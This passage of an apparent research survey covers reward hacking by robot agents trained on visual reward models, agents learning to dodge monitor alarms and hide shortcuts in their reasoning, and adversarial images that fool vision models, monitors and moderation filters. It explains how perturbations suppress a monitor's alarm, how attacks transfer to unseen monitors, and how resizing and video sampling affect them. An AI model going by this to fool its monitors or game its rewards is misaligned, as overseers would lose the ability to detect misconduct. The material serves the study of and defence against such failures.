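The last column is each product divided by the sum of the products, 8.10. Training raises the success rate by 25 percentage points, but it also raises the rate of wrong-object failures by 21 points. A developer who tracks only the success rate may conclude that the judge works well for training. If the judge had scored wrong-object failures 0.2, like the other failures, the same training would have produced 60% successes and only 7% wrong-object failures.

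Training can make the wrong drawer more common even if the judge scores it below the right one. Under gentle training, when β is large, an outcome becomes more common exactly when its average score is above the average over all runs. That average is only 0.32 here because most runs fail and score low, so any outcome that looks like progress easily exceeds it.

Stronger training makes small differences among the highest scores matter more. For example, the judge might slightly favour the wrong drawer, scoring it 0.7 instead of 0.6.

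| β | Successes | Wrong-object failures | Other failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 17% | 14% | 69% |
| 1 | 22% | 20% | 59% |
| 0.2 | 34% | 47% | 19% |
| 0.1 | 30% | 68% | 2% |
| 0.05 | 14% | 86% | 0% |

The success rate first rises and then falls below its starting point. A developer who stops early sees only the rise.

The formula gives only a first approximation for a real agent, because it adjusts how often behaviours the starting agent already showed occur, while real training can also produce new ones.

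### A robot that opens the wrong drawer

In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran this experiment with real reward models. A simulated robot arm had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm. The upper drawer was already partly open. The researchers counted a run as a wrong-object failure if the robot failed the task and pulled the upper drawer more than 20 mm further. The starting agent, which had learned from demonstrations, opened the middle drawer in 17.2% of runs and committed a wrong-object failure in 14.1%.

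The main judge was Robometer, a published reward model for robots. Given the instruction and eight frames of a run, it outputs the probability that the robot has succeeded. As a control, the researchers trained copies of the same agent in the same way but based the reward on the simulator's measurement of how far the middle drawer had opened. Each copy trained on 5,040 runs and was then tested on the same 512 runs. The simulator also measured the test outcomes, so the count of failures didn't depend on any judge.

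| Reward used in training | Change in successes | Change in wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
| RoboReward-8B, a second reward model | +5.9 points | +11.6 points |
| Robometer with its developers' training recipe | +5.7 points | +11.1 points |
| The simulator's measurement | +13.9 points | +1.6 points |

The 95% intervals extend three to five points either way. Wrong-object failures rose by 9.2 to 13.5 points in the five copies trained on Robometer, while the change in the five control copies ranged from a 0.4-point fall to a 4.1-point rise. This difference is much larger than the noise, and the reward caused it, since everything else was the same.

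Luo and colleagues also counted every run in which the upper drawer moved, whatever else happened, in case the control agents had been opening it too without being counted because they also opened the middle one. The share of such runs rose by 15.7 points under Robometer and 5.0 under the control.

A second study compared each test run before and after training, using a different starting agent that had already trained on both reward models. Across five trained copies, 302 runs that had failed in some other way became successes, and 189 became wrong-object failures. Only 45 runs went from success to the wrong drawer, and 50 went from the wrong drawer to success. The extra wrong-object failures therefore came mostly from runs that had already been failing, in which the agent now acted purposefully but on the wrong object. The effect on wrong-object failures was smaller in this study, at 3.8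 points.

The fault also appeared on a physical robot. The researchers ran the agents on a Franka Research 3 arm, with a cabinet built to match the simulation, for 120 trials per condition. The starting agent pulled the wrong drawer in 8.3% of trials, the agents trained on Robometer in 24.2%, and the control agents in 10.0%. The interval for the gap between the Robometer and control agents runs from about 4 to 25 percentage points, so the Robometer agents clearly pulled the wrong drawer more often, though how much more is uncertain. Success rates were low throughout, at 10.8% for the starting agent, 17.5% after Robometer training and 20.0% for the control.

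In a more restricted version of the drawer task, success also eventually fell during training. The researchers froze the robot's control network and trained only a selector that chose among 24 fixed patterns of starting noise, each producing different movements. In one case, Robometer's average score rose from 0.30 to 0.79 while successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64 runs and wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54. The robot could do the task, since the same kind of selector reached 54 successes and one wrong-object failure when the reward was the simulator's measurement.

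These agents misled the judge even though they had no apparent way of intending to. The judge used a separate camera from the robot's two, so the agent never saw the pictures the judge scored. Deliberate deception would require some understanding of what the judge can see, but a robot controller can produce the same misleading pictures without that understanding.

### Why the judge looked accurate

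Robometer would have passed the usual test that a careful developer runs before training. That test measures AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Robometer's AUROC was 0.850 on the starting agent's runs, but only 0.539 when successes were compared with wrong-object failures alone.

The overall figure is a weighted average of the figures for each kind of failure. Of the 424 failures, 72 were wrong-object failures and 352 were other failures, which Robometer separated from successes with an AUROC of .914. Hence

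(72/424) × .539 + (352/424) × .914 ≈ .850.

The easy failures make up 83% of the total, so they dominate the overall AUROC. A judge that scored every wrong-object failure above every success would still reach .76 on this set. Something close to this happened with the second starting agent. Over all runs in that study, Robometer tended to rank wrong-object failures above successes, with an AUROC of .372, but its overall AUROC was still .813.

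To find out what Robometer was responding to, Luo and colleagues kept the frames and changed the instruction. When the instruction was to pick up a cup, all scores fell to nearly zero, so the instruction does affect the scores. But when the instruction named the top drawer, runs that had opened the middle drawer averaged .75, while wrong-object failures, in which the robot had pulled the top one, averaged .60. The scores depend on whether the task is to open a drawer, but very little on which drawer. RoboReward-8B made the same mistake.

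This explains why the training recipe from Robometer's developers didn't help. The recipe ends a run as soon as the success probability passes 0.6, and penalises every step until then. Among runs from the restricted experiment, 89% of wrong-object failures reached that threshold, compared with only 73% of successes. Wrong-object failures also reached it sooner, so they received a smaller total penalty.

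A visual monitor can have the same hidden weakness. If most of the bad runs in its test set are obvious, its overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well it catches subtle ones, such as a payment that looks normal but goes to the wrong account. The developer has to report results for those cases separately.

### Predicting the fault before training

The rule about above-average scores needs only the starting agent's runs, so a developer can apply it before training begins. Luo and colleagues turn it into a check:

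1. Run the starting agent on the test scenes.
2. Label each run a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every run with the reward model.
4. Expect trouble if wrong-object failures score higher on average than the runs they could replace.

The last step depends on the agent. On the drawer task, a wrong-object failure can replace any other run, so it is compared with the average of all runs. In a second task, the robot had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block while a decoy cube stood nearby. The starting agent chose a cube mostly by its position, not its colour, and training could easily shift it from one position to the other. Stacks of the decoy would then replace stacks of the target, so the comparison is between those two outcomes.

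When the decoy was nearly the same red as the target, Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with the cube from the second of the two positions, whichever cube that was. The researchers therefore predicted, before training began, that training would increase wrong-cube stacks only if the decoy stood in the second position.

| Arrangement | Predicted increase | Wrong-cube stacks before and after |
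|---|---|---|
| Target first, near-red decoy second | Yes | 20% → 69% |
| Near-red decoy first, target second | No | 18% → 0% |
| Target first, decoy second, either near-red or blue | No | 18% → 0% |

When the simulator's verdict was the reward, wrong-cube stacks disappeared in the first arrangement too. In the other two arrangements, training on Robometer raised success to 88% and 84%. Swapping two cubes was enough to turn Robometer from a good reward model into a very bad one, so testing a reward model on a single layout can miss this kind of failure.

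The third arrangement shows that the wrong stacks depended on the mix of scenes as well as on the judge's errors. The agent chose a single position for both the near-red scenes and the scenes with a blue decoy. Because Robometer could tell a blue cube from a red one, adding the blue-decoy scenes made the target's position the better choice overall, and the wrong stacks disappeared even in the near-red scenes.

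The check was right in all nine studies, predicting an increase in five and no increase in four. Seven of the predictions were made before training. The other two were made afterwards, for the drawer studies that used Robometer's plain score, including the one with the headline figures. The nine studies also cover only two tasks and mostly use one reward model, so they aren't nine independent tests. Still, the stacking result is hard to explain as luck.

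The check needed 120 to 512 runs in these studies, far fewer than the 5,040 needed to train one copy. Its weak point is the labelling, because someone has to think of wrong-object failures as a category before counting them. A kind of failure that nobody has thought of is grouped with the other failures.

### Putting the other objects back

Luo and colleagues then tried to remove the fault. Training more gently only slowed its development. They also scored each run under two instructions, one naming the requested drawer and one naming the other, and subtracted the second score from the first. This made the ranking worse, because Robometer's scores depend little on which drawer the instruction names.

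Changing the pictures worked. After a run ends, the program restores the simulator's record of each of the eight frames, moves every object the instruction doesn't name back to where it began, and renders the frames again for Robometer to score. Suppose the instruction names the middle drawer. If the robot opened that drawer, the new frames still show it open. If it opened the upper drawer instead, they show an arm near a cabinet where little has changed.

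On the drawer task, this change lowered the average score of wrong-object failures from .61 to .19, while the average score of successes fell only from .64 to .61. Training on the new score raised successes by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9 points, almost exactly matching the control. On the stacking task, in the arrangement that had gone wrong, three trained copies made no wrong-cube stacks, and their success rate rose from 19% to 82%. On the physical robot, agents trained this way pulled the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials instead of 24.2%, with about the same success rate. Those trials took place after the others, which slightly weakens the comparison.

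Rendering the final scene a second time without moving anything back didn't help, so the method's benefit comes from moving objects back. Another experiment gave zero reward whenever an unnamed object moved by more than 1 mm. Training on that rule cut successes on the drawer task from 88 to 25 out of 512, because the starting agent had nudged another drawer in 85 of its 88 successes.

The repair needs no human labels, but it does need a simulator that can restore and edit a scene. Past events in a real kitchen can't be filmed again with the drawers put back. The repair also hides side effects from the judge. If the judge sees every other object back in its place, it can't penalise an agent for knocking over a glass on the way to the drawer. A developer who uses this judge for training would need another check for side effects.

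Where outcome labels are available, a classifier trained on them can be used instead of a visual judge. A small classifier trained on 384 drawer runs, labelled with outcomes from the simulator, gave low scores to wrong-object failures. Training the second starting agent with this classifier raised its success by 15.8 points without increasing wrong-object failures.

### A judge that reports success too early

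Robometer's agents got better at the task, but Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, describe an agent that learned only to earn higher rewards from the judge. They used a general vision-language model to reward a simulated robot for fitting a nut onto a peg. Over five repetitions, the judge's reward rose during training, but the robot never completed the task. The simulator recorded true success separately, so this too is direct evidence of reward hacking.

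On such tasks the judge often reported success as soon as the robot had picked the object up. An agent that gets the full reward at that point gains nothing by completing the harder half of the task that remains. Unlike the wrong-drawer agents, which performed the right action on the wrong object, this one stopped partway through the task, in a state that looked finished.

The researchers' remedy, Demo2Reward, rewrites the judge's instruction before training starts. It uses a few recordings of the task done properly, typically three to ten, and cuts each recording off at every possible point. Most of the resulting clips show an unfinished task, so a handful of good demonstrations yields many labelled failures. A second vision-language model looks at some of the judge's mistakes and proposes a better wording. The program keeps the new wording if it improves

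(share of unfinished clips rejected) + 0.01 × (share of finished clips accepted).

The weights penalise false acceptances far more heavily than false rejections. That suits training, where a false rejection only wastes a run. But a judge that rejects everything scores 1.00 out of 1.01, and the search can get stuck there, so Gumbsch and colleagues repeat the search from several starting points with different models and keep the best result. Judges with the rewritten instructions produced better agents than the existing methods they tried on a range of simulated tasks. The approach also worked on a real robot that had to put a lid on a pot.

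Demo2Reward suits the fault it was built to correct, because an expert's recording contains many moments when the task is unfinished. But the recording hardly ever shows the expert successfully opening the wrong drawer, so the clips give the second model no basis for warning about that mistake. A developer worried about wrong-object failures would have to record some on purpose.

### What a score curve can show

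Both robot studies could compare the judge's score with the true outcome. When nobody has measured the outcome, researchers often infer reward hacking from the shape of the score curve alone, which is much weaker evidence.

In *Visual-ERM*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained agents to look at a chart and write code that redraws it. One of the rewards they examined measures how similar the two pictures are using DINO, an image encoder. Encoders of this kind learn to ignore small shifts in position and size because these rarely change what an object is, but on a chart a small shift can change the data. The researchers show a redrawn chart that scored above 0.99 for similarity despite errors in the colour bar, the positions of the bubbles and the vertical axis.

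During training the DINO score rose quickly and then levelled off, which Liu and colleagues interpret as reward hacking. That may be right, but a score also levels off when it is close to its maximum or when the agent has learned what it can. Their own test results complicate this interpretation, because training with DINO raised the average score on a separate chart benchmark from 69.6 to 76.1. Training with Visual-ERM, the researchers' own reward model, raised it to 78.0. DINO therefore produced over three quarters of the improvement that Visual-ERM did, some of it probably because the agent's code ran without errors more often. The difference was larger with another starting agent, whose score rose from 67.4 to 72.5 with DINO and to 77.5 with Visual-ERM.

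The evidence is stronger on another task, converting images of tables into text. Agents trained on the older rewards did worse on this task than they had before training. This shows that the rewards were poor training signals, but it doesn't show which of their errors the agents exploited.

Visual-ERM compares the original picture with the redrawn one and lists the differences, giving the type, location and severity of each. The reward falls as the severities add up, and code that fails to draw anything loses a separate bonus. Developers can inspect the list when scores look too good. The score under Visual-ERM rose throughout training, but the shape of that curve doesn't prove that the reward works. The support for Visual-ERM comes from the benchmark results.

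Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, measured quality separately from reward. They trained models that answer or refuse questions about pictures. Most of their rewards were simple rules applied to the text, not visual judges. One rule scored only the form of the answer and favoured refusal. Under this rule, the smallest model's reward rose while its quality fell by about one point on a ten-point scale, and 42.6% of its answers counted as reward hacking. For a model 16 times larger, the rate was 18.3%, but 54.9% of its answers were still worse than before this training. Another vision-language model of the same family judged quality, so this measure is more direct than a score curve but less direct than a simulator's record.

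They also found that rewarding the model for mentioning things in the picture, as detected by keywords, led to more reward hacking than rewarding the answer alone. On chart questions, using a vision-language model to check the claims against the picture reduced reward hacking.

### Pages that don't render

For agents that build web pages, a simple safeguard is to give no reward when there is no valid screenshot to judge. *ReLook* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) runs the agent's code in an isolated browser and takes three screenshots, one after the page loads and two more at one-second intervals. A vision-language model scores the page from the screenshots, the code and the user's request. If any required screenshot is invalid, the reward is zero, even if the code looks plausible. With this rule and prompts that asked for code a browser can run, the share of pages that rendered properly rose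 from about 40% to about 80% over training.

The rule closes one loophole, but it doesn't help with a page that renders beautifully and doesn't work.

The researchers also used a different model for the final evaluation than for training, which helps only if the two models make different errors. Five human annotators then compared pages from the trained and untrained agents on 100 tasks. By majority vote, they preferred the trained agent's page on 50 tasks, the untrained agent's on 20, and neither on 30. This is reasonable evidence of real improvement, but it doesn't rule out reward hacking on some tasks.

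ReLook's clearest example of reward hacking came from a penalty on bad revisions. The agent could ask the judge for feedback and revise its page, but some revisions scored worse than the previous version, so Li and colleagues first penalised those. The agent responded by asking for feedback less often, which avoided the penalty without improving its revisions. The researchers then accepted a revision only if it beat the best score so far, with up to ten attempts per round, which removed the incentive to stop revising. But keeping the highest-scoring of several attempts also favours pages the judge has overrated, because the accepted score is never rechecked.

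### When alarms become penalties

A developer can also use a monitor's alarms as penalties, and the reweighting formula predicts the effect. Suppose 3% of an agent's runs contain misconduct, and the monitor catches two thirds of them with no false alarms. The developer then trains the agent with β = 0.2 and subtracts one point for each alarm. Training multiplies the rate of caught misconduct by exp(−5), or about 0.007, while misconduct the monitor misses stays at about 1% of runs.

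Misconduct has fallen from 3% of runs to 1%, which is a real gain, but the monitor now catches only about 1% of what remains, compared with 67% before. Alarms have fallen by 99%, so a developer who judged success by alarms would badly overestimate the improvement. If misconduct also adds 0.2 to the task score, missed misconduct rises to 2.7% of runs. The agent then misbehaves nearly as often as at the start, but the monitor raises almost no alarms.

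All of this can happen without the agent knowing about the monitor. Training can even put a hidden signal into pictures, as it did with CycleGAN, a program that translates images from one style to another.

Evidence of this kind of shift comes from text. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that penalised a model's written reasoning. During the run, the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Words associated with such shortcuts became 61% rarer while signs of the shortcuts themselves became 26% more common, so the reasoning became a poorer guide to what the model was doing.

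A developer who trains an agent on a monitor's alarms therefore needs another way to count misconduct, such as a second monitor that has different blind spots and is never used to compute the reward. If the first monitor's alarms fall much faster than the second monitor's, the agent has probably learned to avoid alarms more than to avoid misconduct.

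## How small changes to an image mislead a vision model

During training, an agent can discover misleading pictures by trial and error. A person can also make one directly by changing an ordinary picture just enough that a model misreads it. Researchers have studied these adversarial images since 2013, and their experiments are the main evidence that people can mislead vision models on purpose. The experiments assume that someone can alter the picture before the model receives it, which a monitored agent may or may not be able to do.

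### The worst change within a limit

Let *x* be a picture, written as a list of pixel values between 0 and 1, and let *y* be the correct answer. The loss *L*(*x*, *y*) measures how wrong the model's answer is, for instance by how little probability it gives to *y*. An adversarial image is *x* + δ, where the list of changes δ solves

maximise *L*(*x* + δ, *y*), subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value *i*.

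The limit ε keeps the altered picture close to the original. With ε = 0.01, a colour value changes by at most about 2.5 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, which few people would notice.

An adversarial image contains small changes chosen to increase the model's error as much as possible. Dust on a lens or heavy compression also changes pixel values, but those changes aren't chosen to mislead the model. Nobody can compute the exact maximum error for a real network, so researchers search for a change that comes close to it.

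In a targeted attack, the adversary looks for the change that makes one particular wrong answer most likely. When the model has thousands of possible answers, this is much harder than causing just any error. For a monitor that answers only "alarm" or "no alarm", the two goals are the same, because the only wrong answer for a screen that should raise an alarm is "no alarm".

### How tiny changes add up

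Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. For each picture they tried, in every network they studied, they found a hard-to-see change that caused an error. In one set of photographs, the network classified every altered version as "ostrich".

Szegedy and colleagues also compared these adversarial changes with random noise. On handwritten digits, changes with a typical size of 0.06 per pixel reduced a network's accuracy to zero. Random noise about 16 times as strong made the digits hard for a person to read, yet the network still classified half of them correctly. The researchers concluded that adversarial images lie in rare "pockets" that random sampling seldom finds.

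A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered a simpler explanation, which starts from a linear model. Such a model multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results:

*s* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ.

If each pixel value moves by ε in the direction that raises the score, the small increases add up to ε*mn*, where *m* is the average size of a weight and *n* is the number of pixel values.

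A colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values. With an average weight of 0.001 and a change of 0.01, the score shifts by

0.01 × 0.001 × 150,528 ≈ 1.5.

If the signs of the changes are random instead, most of the contributions cancel. The typical shift is ε*m*√*n*, or about 0.004, assuming all the weights have the same size. The aligned change has 388 times the effect, although it moves no pixel any further.

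A shift of 1.5 in a monitor's score can reverse its decision. Suppose the monitor converts its score to a probability with the standard logistic function and raises an alarm at 50%. A bad screen with a score of 0.75 gets a probability of 68%, which sets off the alarm. Lowering the score by 1.5 reduces the probability to 32%, and the monitor raises no alarm. Random changes to the image, of the same size as the changes that caused this shift, would typically move the 68% by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

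In a linear model, an aligned change has √*n* times the effect of a random one, where *n* is the number of values in the image, so the ratio grows with the size of the image. For a 1456 × 819 screenshot, which has about 3.6 million values, the ratio is about 1,900.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested the idea on nonlinear networks by altering digits with a quick method that treats the network as linear. The changes were larger than those in the 2013 experiments, but people could still read the digits easily. One network misread 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A monitor's confidence is therefore a poor guide to whether someone has altered the picture. Training the network on digits with random noise barely helped, and the error rate stayed between 86% and 90%. This fits the arithmetic, because random noise almost never points in the harmful direction.

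Deep networks do depart from the linear model, however. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an image and its adversarial version did not lie in the same linear region of the network, and that the network was less linear along the adversarial direction than along random ones. The linear model still explains how tiny changes can add up, but it can't predict how far a real monitor's score would move.

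### Patterns that are real but fragile

The linear account doesn't explain why a network would give weight to details that people can't see. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that those details carry real information. Training rewards a network for using anything that helps it predict the answer, whether or not a person would notice it.

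They make this precise for a task with two answers, written as *y* = +1 and *y* = −1. A feature *f* is a number computed from the picture. It is useful if it tends to agree with the correct answer:

E[*y* *f*(*x*)] > 0.

It is robust if it still tends to agree after an adversary has made the worst allowed change:

E[min *y* *f*(*x* + δ)] > 0, with the minimum over all allowed δ.

A feature can be useful without being robust. For example, a bank's confirmation pages might share a faint texture from the way the site draws its letters. A monitor could learn to recognise the pages partly by that texture, which would work well on ordinary screenshots. But a tiny change to the pixels could erase the texture or add it to another page.

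To show that such patterns exist in ordinary photographs, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabeled to people. They altered each picture slightly so that a standard network classified it as something else, then labeled it with that class. A picture that still looked like a dog might be labeled "cat". They trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on unaltered, correctly labeled pictures.

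| Training pictures | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, new labels chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, new labels chosen by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing would give 10% accuracy. The last row is the most convincing result. Under a fixed rule, such as labelling every dog "cat", a network that learned from the visible content would get the test pictures wrong. A network could do well only by learning from the invisible changes, so these must contain patterns that also occur in real pictures of the new class.

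The result may not hold for all adversarial images. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) distinguish images that exploit fragile patterns in the data from "adversarial bugs", which exploit quirks of one trained network. In their tests, many of the smallest successful changes were bugs, while larger ones mostly used patterns in the data.

Crawford and colleagues also repeated another of the 2019 experiments, which tried to remove the fragile patterns from the training pictures so that ordinary training would produce a resistant network. At one common size of change, the resulting network classified only 2.0% of altered pictures correctly, compared with 61.6% for a network trained on adversarial images. They found that the cleaned pictures still contained fragile patterns. Developers therefore can't assume that filtering a monitor's training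 data makes it safe.

### Why one image misleads several models

An adversarial image made for one model often misleads another, a tendency known as transfer. Without transfer, an outsider would need detailed access to a company's monitor to mislead it.

Szegedy and colleagues measured how often images altered to mislead one digit-reading network also misled another of a different size. Images made for the larger network misled the smaller one 20.3% of the time, and images made for the smaller one misled the larger 6.6% of the time. Random noise stronger than these alterations caused no errors in either network. This transfer between networks can be nearly complete when the alterations are larger. Goodfellow and colleagues trained twelve networks of the same design from different random starting points and combined their answers. Images altered to mislead all twelve made the combined answer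 wrong 91.1% of the time, and images altered to mislead just one did so 87.9% of the time.

The linear model shows why two networks needn't be very similar. Suppose someone aligns the changes with the weights of one model, and a second model's weights have the same sign for a share *q* of the pixel values. If all weights are equal in size, the second model's score shifts by

ε*mn*(2*q* − 1).

If the signs agree for only 60% of the values, the shift is still 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3, about 78 times the typical effect of random changes. At 50% agreement, the contributions cancel, so nothing transfers.

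Models trained on similar data tend to agree more often than that because they learn similar things. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training five network designs on relabelled pictures that they had altered to mislead a network called ResNet-50. The designs that learned most from these pictures were also the ones that ResNet-50's adversarial images misled most often. This is what we would expect if an image made to mislead one model also misleads others because they rely on the same fragile patterns.

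*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) proposes that small changes can mislead a network because it represents more concepts than it has dimensions. The representations overlap, so a change aimed at one concept disturbs others. Models trained on similar data develop similar overlaps, which would explain why a change that misleads one model can also mislead another. The direct evidence comes from small artificial networks in which the researchers could control the overlap. It shows that the mechanism can cause this transfer between models, but not how much it contributes in a large model.

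An altered image that fools one model can also fool another, so keeping a monitor's weights secret offers limited protection. A second monitor built from a similar model may also miss the same altered screenshot.

### Tests on production models

Most of this evidence comes from small networks that choose among a few labels. But in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) tested six large vision-language models: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.2, Qwen 3.6 Plus and Llama 4 Maverick. They had no access to the models' inner workings, so their success depended on transfer, meaning that images altered to fool other models also had to fool these six. All six are older than GPT-6 Astra.

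The altered pictures led models to call photographs of well-known historical events fake, mistake a dangerous medicine for a harmless one, or misidentify people. Models also recommended a cheap watch over a better one and failed to recognise content that they would normally refuse to handle. When shown eight altered photographs of historical events, Claude Opus 4.6 called the event fake in 37.5% of answers, GPT-5.4 in 67.5% and Grok 4.2 in 97.5%.

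The largest tests covered two families of tasks, one of which was recognising people. The researchers altered photographs of ten public figures so that a model might mistake each person for each of the other nine, giving 90 pictures. This test didn't include GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 because they decline to identify people.

| Model | Failed to give the right name | Gave the intended wrong name |
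|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.2 | 95.6% | 54.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 95.6% | 35.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 87.8% | 48.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.4% | 22.2% |

The other family was content moderation, which is close to a visual monitor's job. Three image generators refused to make cartoon versions of ten explicit pictures. After the researchers altered the pictures, the generators accepted between 70% and 100% of the requests, depending on the generator and on what the altered picture was meant to resemble. Two commercial detectors of explicit images also classified the altered versions as neutral, with an average confidence of about 91%.

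The paper's overall range of 22% to 100% combines these two families, so it mixes naming a chosen person with accepting a forbidden request. It isn't an estimate of how often someone could mislead a monitor. The researchers selected suitable pictures by hand, which probably raised the rates. But they used only basic methods, and a determined adversary could try many versions and keep the one that worked. When the change to the image was held to half the usual limit, the models almost never gave the intended wrong name.

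In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 described a portrait and its altered version as showing two different people, and GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.2 made similar errors. But when the researchers asked the models to pick the manipulated picture, all three chose correctly and pointed to visible noise. The models could detect the alteration but didn't use that information when answering a different question.

### What a misled but honest model would say

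These attacks change what the model takes the picture to show, without making it lie or ignore its instructions. Zhang and colleagues use this to set an upper limit on what such an attack can achieve. They imagine an adversary who can make the model see any other picture in place of the real one. Even this adversary gets only the answer that an honest model would give about the replacement.

They illustrate the limit with an image of a headline about an unnamed billionaire's death, altered so that Grok would mistake it for a photograph of Elon Musk. When they asked Grok about a death, it rejected the story because it found nothing to support it. When they asked only who the picture showed, it answered "Elon Musk", which was honest given what it perceived but misleading to anyone who could see the headline.

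In the invoice example, making the monitor mistake the payment page for a photograph of a dog would achieve little, because an honest monitor would report that it couldn't see a payment. The replacement would have to look like a payment to the right account and fit the rest of the trajectory. The more information a monitor has from other sources, such as the amount and account number in a text log, the fewer replacements would pass. A monitor that receives only one screenshot and the question "Does this look normal?" has much less to check the image against.

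### Disrupting an answer and dictating one

Success rates also depend on what counts as success. In *VisInject*, Liu and Lao (2026) altered pictures to try to make models include a chosen phrase, such as a web address or a request for a card number, in their answers to ordinary questions about the picture. They compared 6,615 pairs of answers, each with one answer about the original picture and one about the altered version, using seven phrases, seven pictures and four small open models.

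| Result | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| The wording of the answer changed noticeably | 66.4% |
| A language model judged the answer substantially different | 46.6% |
| The answer contained anything related to the chosen phrase | 0.756% |
| The answer contained the phrase itself, or nearly so | 0.030% |

The attack disrupted answers about 88 times as often as it produced content even loosely related to the target phrase, or 62 times as often by the stricter measure of disruption. Only two answers contained the phrase itself. A study that counted every changed answer as a success would make the attack look far more precise than it was.

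The wording changed in 66.4% of pairs on average, but the rate varied sharply by model. It was at least 98.6% for three models and zero for the fourth, BLIP-2, which supplied a third of the pairs. Excluding BLIP-2 raises the rate of related content to only 1.1%.

Zhang and colleagues got much higher rates with changes that were usually half as large, but they had an easier goal, which was to make the model mistake one thing for another in whatever words it chose. They also note that altered images meant to carry instructions transfer less reliably than those meant to cause misrecognition.

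The result suggests that an agent would find it difficult to dictate a monitor's report in detail. But if the monitor only gives a yes-or-no verdict, disrupting its reading of the image might be enough to suppress an alarm. That depends partly on how the developer treats a confused answer. If the monitor raises an alarm whenever it can't describe the screen coherently, disruption would tend to cause false alarms instead of misses.

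### Attacks made for older networks

Vision-language models also held up well in a study of driving. *Toward Inherently Robust VLMs Against Visual Perception Attacks* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues, 2025) compared them with older single-task networks under three published attacks: shadows on traffic signs, dirty-looking patches on the road, and camouflage patterns on vehicles. A person can see these changes, unlike the tiny pixel changes in the other studies.

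The researchers first trained six vision-language models on the driving tasks, because the best of them recognised only 31% of traffic signs without that training. The table shows how far accuracy then fell under attack. The last column averages the paper's results for the six models, each trained once on a single task and once on all three together.

| Task | Fall for older networks | Average fall for vision-language models |
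|---|---|---|
| Recognising traffic signs | 39 and 73 points | 12 points |
| Choosing a steering direction | 40 points | 8 points |
| Detecting vehicles | 33 points | 5.5 points |

The paper reports an average fall of less than 8% for vision-language models, but the falls it lists average 8.5 points. Some models lost up to 15.8 points on traffic signs. The strongest model, NVILA-8B, lost less than 0.3 points on the other two tasks.

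The difference from the older networks is large, but all three attacks came from research on conventional driving systems, and the study reports none tailored to the vision-language models. The worst change for a vision-language model would cause at least as much loss as these attacks did. The study is therefore good evidence that these attacks transfer poorly to the newer models, but weak evidence that the newer models are robust. This is why it can be consistent with the high success rates of attacks on production models.

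### Resized screenshots and video

A payment page is mostly text, unlike most of these test pictures. Zhang and colleagues found that text makes a model harder to mislead. Misleading the models took much larger changes to pictures of medicine boxes than to ordinary photographs, and even then the models often mentioned what was really printed on the box.

They also tested screenshots of news articles. Altering only the photograph misled none of the models, apparently because they could read the text around it. Altering the whole page worked better. With one article, Grok and Qwen named the wrong person in every attempt, while the other four models never did. With another, every model except Llama was wrong every time, although the title named the right person. But when the researchers asked what the article said about the person, which directed attention to the text, the model gave the right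 name. A monitor that has to copy out the account number before giving a verdict may therefore be harder to mislead than one that gives only an overall impression.

In a single test, one altered product picture among ordinary search results changed the recommendation of ChatGPT Atlas, a browser agent. Text protects a model only when the text contradicts the false impression the image gives. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Liu and Lao tried to make a model read one account number as another, so their results don't show how hard that would be.

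Resizing could weaken an adversarial image by averaging neighbouring pixels. Shrinking a 3840 × 2160 screenshot to 1456 × 819 combines about seven pixels into one. Averaging typically makes the changes to those pixels about 2.6 times smaller if their signs are random, but doesn't reduce them if they all go in the same direction. Resizing therefore removes fine-grained changes more effectively than broad ones.

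The closest measurement comes from Crawford and colleagues, who randomly cropped, flipped, slightly rotated and recoloured adversarial images. Ordinary adversarial images kept their false label 95.1% of the time. Images designed not to transfer to other models kept it only 3.9% of the time, and the network usually classified them correctly again. The images that could mislead a monitor unfamiliar to the attacker may therefore also be the ones that still work after processing. However, the experiment used tiny images and a network trained on the same kinds of distortion, so it is only indirect evidence about shrinking a screenshot.

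Zhang and colleagues report that a screenshot of any of their altered pictures still misleads reverse image search. BLIP-2, however, halves the width and height of its input, and Liu and Lao list this shrinking among several possible reasons why the model was immune, though they didn't test it. A developer would have to measure how screenshots and shrinking affect altered images in the monitor's own pipeline.

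None of these studies tested a monitor that watches video, where an adversary might have to mislead the monitor on many frames. If each altered frame had an independent 90% chance of hiding a problem, all the frames in a 20-frame clip would hide it only 12% of the time. But neighbouring frames look alike, so the monitor would probably make the same mistake on them, and the true figure could be much closer to 90%. If a two-second event appears in only one sampled frame, the adversary needs to mislead the monitor on just that frame.

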